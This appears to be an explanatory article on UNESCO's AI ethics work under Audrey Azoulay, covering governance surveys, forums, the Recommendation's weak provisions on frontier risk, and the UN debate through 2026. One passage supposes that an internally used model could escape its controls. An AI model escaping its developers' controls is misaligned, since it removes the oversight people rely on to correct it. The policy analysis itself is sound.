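UNESCO has since studied 2,972 companies in 11 sectors with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, and published the results in March 2026. About 44% said publicly that they had an AI strategy, and 40% reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI. Only 13%, or roughly 390 companies, said their strategy followed a formal governance framework, and just over half of those named the EU AI Act. About 12% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Very few disclosed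 audits by outsiders, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*.

The researchers found no report of any AI impact assessment at 72% of the companies. Thomson Reuters presented this as evidence that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the data cannot support. A language model read the companies' public documents and recorded only what they stated explicitly, so a firm that assessed its systems without disclosing it could look the same as a firm that did no assessments. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the results. The sample also favoured large companies, so it provides little evidence about small ones.

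Even with those limits, the figures are discouraging. Large companies have reason to advertise good practice, yet most reported nothing on impact assessments. Because this was the project's first year, the data cannot show whether practice improved after Kranj.

### Guidance, networks and forums

Alongside the assessments, UNESCO advises people who make or apply rules on AI. AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network of more than 100 specialists from over 30 countries, helps governments with policy and legislation. In August 2024 UNESCO published a consultation paper for lawmakers on nine ways to regulate AI, from broad principles to rules on liability. It works with the European Commission and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority to prepare regulators to supervise AI, including under the EU AI Act. It also offers AI training to judges and prosecutors, and co-leads the UN's inter-agency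 working group on AI with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology.

UNESCO gave money and advice for the African Union's continental AI strategy, using the results of its assessments in Africa. Azoulay's staff did more there than in any other region to act on her 2018 article. But the region also lacks data centres and engineers, which advice cannot supply.

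UNESCO has worked separately on AI in education. Its September 2023 guidance on generative AI, published less than a year after ChatGPT's release, recommended a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in class. A year later, UNESCO published frameworks of the AI skills that students and teachers need. In September 2026, after Azoulay had left, UNESCO reported large gaps between public and private universities' approaches to AI in Latin America and called for more investment and stronger governance, according to Times Higher Education's *Latin America must address ‘uneven’ AI adoption across region* (2026).

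The Global Forums bring these groups together, and UNESCO uses them to announce new projects. At the third forum, in Bangkok in June 2025, UNESCO launched networks for AI supervisors and for academics, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The fourth, in Riyadh in September 2026, was the first since Azoulay's departure. It drew 1,200 people, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026).

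More than 60 ministers and other representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). After a closed ministerial meeting, UNESCO, Saudi Arabia and a Saudi-based AI ethics centre issued a joint statement calling for more international cooperation on "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI (translated from allAfrica's *Afrique*, 2026).

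Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI, and that the Riyadh forum would look for ways to put ethical principles into practice. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, wanted countries to share principles but fit their policies to national priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Delegates had argued over a similar point in 2021. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, was concerned about whether people could keep control of AI as its capabilities grew.

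## How do Azoulay's views on AI relate to concern about frontier risk?

Azoulay's speeches on AI dealt mainly with human rights, inequality and the reliability of information. She said little in them about frontier risk, the danger that the most capable models could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of human control. She and UNESCO did agree with the people most worried about this risk that governments have to set the rules, because self-regulation by companies is not enough. But in March 2023, when more than 1,000 people called for a pause in training the most powerful models, UNESCO overstated the Recommendation's protections by replying that it already provided all the necessary safeguards.

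### Rules for online platforms

A month before that reply, Azoulay opened Internet for Trust, a UNESCO conference in Paris on regulating social media and other platforms. She argued that disinformation and conspiracy theories did not start on social networks, but that "in the absence of regulation, they flourish there much better than the truth", according to UN News' *Internet for Trust Conference discusses guidelines for online platforms*. She called free speech essential and warned countries against writing rules in isolation, because "information disruption is a global problem". UNRIC's *We need an Internet for Trust* has a longer extract from the speech. Dawn's *Unesco conference tackles disinformation, hate speech* (2023) quotes her as saying that only a full evaluation of the technology could ensure it did not compromise human rights.

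This was close to her 2018 case for a text on AI, except that the laws would now cover platforms.

UNESCO published its guidelines for platforms in November 2023, after consultations that drew more than 10,000 comments. The Secretariat issued them without a vote by Member States, so they have less standing than the Recommendation. Under the guidelines, large platforms should assess the risks to human rights before major design changes and elections. People concerned about frontier risk also want companies to look for harm before they release a product. But the harms these people fear most might leave no chance to correct a mistake, whereas a platform that misjudges the effect of a new feature can usually withdraw it.

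### UNESCO's answer to the call for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many AI researchers. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety protocols that outsiders could audit. The signatories feared propaganda and job losses, but also that people might lose control of civilisation to machines.

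On 30 March, UNESCO called on governments to apply the Recommendation in full immediately. Azoulay presented this as a reaction to the letter, according to Ghana News Agency's *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*. She said the world needed "stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence: this is the challenge of our time". She added that the Recommendation "sets the appropriate normative framework" and that it was "high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level". The longest version of her statement, in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Calls on Governments to Implement Global Ethical Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, ends with an appeal to governments to "walk the talk".

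The claim that the Recommendation provides "all necessary safeguards" came from UNESCO's press release, as Fox News reported, not from Azoulay's quotation. CGTN's *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023) attributed the claim to her, as did China Daily. Her own words are easier to defend. She called the framework appropriate and asked governments to write laws, which suggests she did not think the text was enough on its own. She did, however, lead the agency that issued the release.

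Azoulay's statement neither supported nor opposed a pause. The concerns UNESCO listed included discrimination, gender stereotypes, disinformation, privacy and environmental rights, but not loss of control. UNESCO also worked on a much slower timetable than the signatories, who wanted laboratories to stop within days. It said that more than 40 countries were already working with it and that governments would report on their progress every four years.

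The two sides agreed more on what should happen after a pause. The signatories wanted regulators for AI, independent audits, and liability for harm, and UNESCO's Recommendation has provisions on all three. But it has no provision like their proposal that governments track the large computing clusters on which companies train frontier models.

### Were the safeguards there?

UNESCO could cite several paragraphs of the Recommendation as relevant to frontier risk. Where AI could harm people or society, paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment and measures to "preclude the occurrence of such harm". Paragraph 26 reserves irreversible decisions for humans, and paragraph 51 calls for broad testing before release. Paragraph 55 tells governments to investigate and prevent malicious uses with the help of researchers. Paragraph 64 asks governments and companies to keep supporting research on safety and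 security risks.

Paragraph 86 may be the most useful to someone worried about frontier risk. It calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards are good enough to justify using it. Without such evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". This would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the sentence is in the section on the environment, between passages on energy-efficient methods and environmental damage, so a company could argue that it applies only to environmental issues.

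UNESCO's claim has bigger problems. The principle on safety and security is only two sentences long. Paragraph 1 limits the Recommendation to ethical issues "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", which is education, science, culture and communication. The whole text is voluntary. None of its 141 paragraphs specifies a level of capability at which a developer should take extra precautions, or a test result after which a developer should stop.

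Suppose a laboratory is training a model and finds halfway through that it can break into well-defended computer networks. Under paragraph 25, the laboratory should assess the risk and prevent harm, but it can decide for itself whether to continue. The testing in paragraph 51 should take place before a system reaches the market. A model that the laboratory uses only internally never reaches the market, although it could still escape its controls or be stolen. The prohibition in paragraph 57 comes closest to a halt condition, but it covers systems that public authorities adopt and would not stop a private company's training run.

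The Recommendation's voluntary status does not explain this gap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies voluntarily promised to define thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. The promise had no enforcement mechanism either, but a journalist could at least check whether a company had published a threshold and kept to it.

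An earlier draft came slightly closer to addressing frontier risk. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), by the expert group, called for continuous research on the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms". The experts did not define "long-term AI", but they probably meant systems far more capable than those of 2020. The call for research remains in paragraph 64 of the adopted text, but without either phrase. The experts also suggested that states consider an international legal framework and certify AI systems in a similar way to medical devices, with classes based on likely impact. Member States adopted a text without the legal framework and kept certification as a form of "soft governance".

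These changes made the text less useful for addressing frontier risk, though the draft had no thresholds either. Few governments were thinking about such risks in 2021, and it would be unfair to blame the drafters for not foreseeing GPT-4. UNESCO's staff had less excuse in March 2023, when they presented the text, which predated ChatGPT, as a complete answer to a letter about the systems that might follow GPT-4.

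### The evidence for present harms

UNESCO justifies its priorities by pointing to harm that AI already does. Gabriela Ramos said there were "thousands of examples", including severe gender bias, according to Research Professional News' *UN science agency proposes strict ethical guidelines as race for artificial intelligence*. UNESCO later published its own studies.

In March 2024 UNESCO released *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, a study of gender bias in three language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers examined which words the models associated with men's and women's names, and had the models complete sentences and write stories about different kinds of people. Llama 2 described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. About 70% of its completions of sentences about gay people were negative, compared with about 60% of GPT-2's. Azoulay argued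 that even small biases matter in tools that shape the perceptions of millions of people.

Her argument about scale is sound, but the choice of models weakens the study. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was never a consumer chatbot, and GPT-4 had been available for a year when UNESCO published. The two older open models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, also gave the worst results, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots most people were using by then. Later research suggests that the problem persisted but became less visible. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues published tests of eight newer models trained to avoid prejudice. The models rarely expressed stereotypes openly, but they still linked women with home and men with careers in word association tests, and these associations affected the models' choices between people.

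UNESCO's report on the Holocaust, published with the World Jewish Congress in June 2024, collected examples of AI errors, including one in which ChatGPT invented a Nazi campaign of mass drowning. Azoulay warned that distortion of this kind could spread antisemitism. The examples are reason enough for teachers to be careful, but the report did not measure how common such errors are.

The energy study, which UNESCO carried out with University College London, appeared in July 2025 as the UN's AI for Good summit opened in Geneva, according to the trade publication ActuIA. Computer scientists measured the electricity used by open language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024. Shortening prompts and answers cut electricity use by more than half. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely saved up to 44%, and using small specialised models for jobs such as translation and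 summarising saved up to 90%. These savings apply to particular tasks and are mostly best cases, and people may ask for more answers if they become cheaper. The study gives developers good practical advice on saving energy, but it did not measure how much damage AI does to the environment.

Together, the three publications establish that present harms are real, but not that they are worse than the harms frontier models might cause. UNESCO did not try to compare the two.

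### Paris and Bangkok

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It was the third in a series that Britain started in 2023 to discuss the safety of frontier AI, but its agenda was much wider. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the power of AI was "in the hands of a few" and called for "global guardrails", according to UN Geneva's *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* (2025). US Vice-President JD Vance responded to such demands by saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry as it's taking off".

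UNESCO's main contribution was a ministerial session on preparing countries for AI. Ministers from 11 countries spoke, including Peru, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025). The Philippine minister described training 49,000 people in data science and AI. None of the 11 countries was home to a leading frontier laboratory. UNESCO served these countries best, but they could do little about how the laboratories behaved.

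The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) listed the Recommendation among existing international initiatives and covered only civilian uses of AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it. British officials said it did too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. The summit was a step backwards from 2023 for people concerned about frontier risk, but closer to a success for Azoulay's agency, because inclusion, sustainability and access had become the main subjects.

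In June 2025 Azoulay gave the keynote speech at UNESCO's Global Forum on AI in Bangkok, her last such forum as Director-General. She praised AI's potential for farming, economic development and health care in remote areas, but warned that it could widen the gap between people who benefit and people left behind. She said UNESCO's mission was "to prepare the world for AI—and to prepare AI for the world", and reported that it had trained more than 8,000 judges and other legal professionals. *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), an account of the speech, does not cover loss of control or limits for the most capable models.

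Her concern for cultural diversity may lead to an agreement more binding than the Recommendation. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, reports that by February 2026, after she had left UNESCO, a large majority of the parties to its 2005 convention on cultural diversity supported adding a protocol on AI.

### Which should come first?

The day after UNESCO's statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers critical of large language models published their own reply to the open letter. They argued that talk of hypothetical machine minds distracted from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Ramos similarly argued for acting on known harms, but she didn't attack people who worry about the future. A court can examine what happened to people already harmed by a biased system, but nobody can measure the probability of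 losing control of AI in the same way.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, give frontier risk much higher priority. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. The main argument for this priority is that some disasters leave no chance to learn from mistakes. A government can compensate tenants whom an algorithm wrongly refused housing benefit and then fix the algorithm, but it cannot do this after an engineered pandemic, so precautions have to come first, even when the evidence is incomplete. Critics replied that companies gained from describing their products as dangerously powerful. That is a reason to distrust the companies' motives, but it does not apply to Hinton,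 who had just left Google to speak freely, or Bengio, who worked at a university.

In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that concern about catastrophic AI risks distracts from concern about AI's immediate harms. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle the matter for ministries, where officials who spend time on one subject have less for the other.

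Some people want the same institutions to deal with both sets of concerns. On the day of UNESCO's statement, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions of GPT-4. It called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety", CGTN reported. The complaint combined UNESCO's concerns with a demand to halt new releases, and went to a regulator that already had legal powers over companies. Bengio also led an international scientific report on AI safety, published in January 2025, that covered bias and privacy as well as cyberattacks and loss of control.

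This third view is the most convincing on legal questions. Independent audits, protection for whistle-blowers and clear liability would help both a tenant whose claim was wrongly refused and an engineer who found that a laboratory had hidden a dangerous test result. But testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes secure facilities, specialists and access to the model before release. UNESCO has none of these, and adding a paragraph to the Recommendation would not provide them.

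### The UN debate in 2026

UN Geneva reported that Guterres urged countries at the Paris summit to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, open to every UN member. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses research on the opportunities and risks of AI, but it cannot tell governments what to do. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026.

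These bodies could combine the two agendas, since their work ranges from unequal access to the dangers of the most capable systems. They also moved the centre of the UN's debate away from UNESCO, although control of AI came up at UNESCO's forum in Riyadh that September. Like UNESCO, neither body has power over companies.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. UNESCO's Member States left independent oversight out of the Recommendation in 2021, choosing to monitor themselves. Azoulay appears to have said little in public about AI since leaving office, and has not taken a prominent part in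 this debate.
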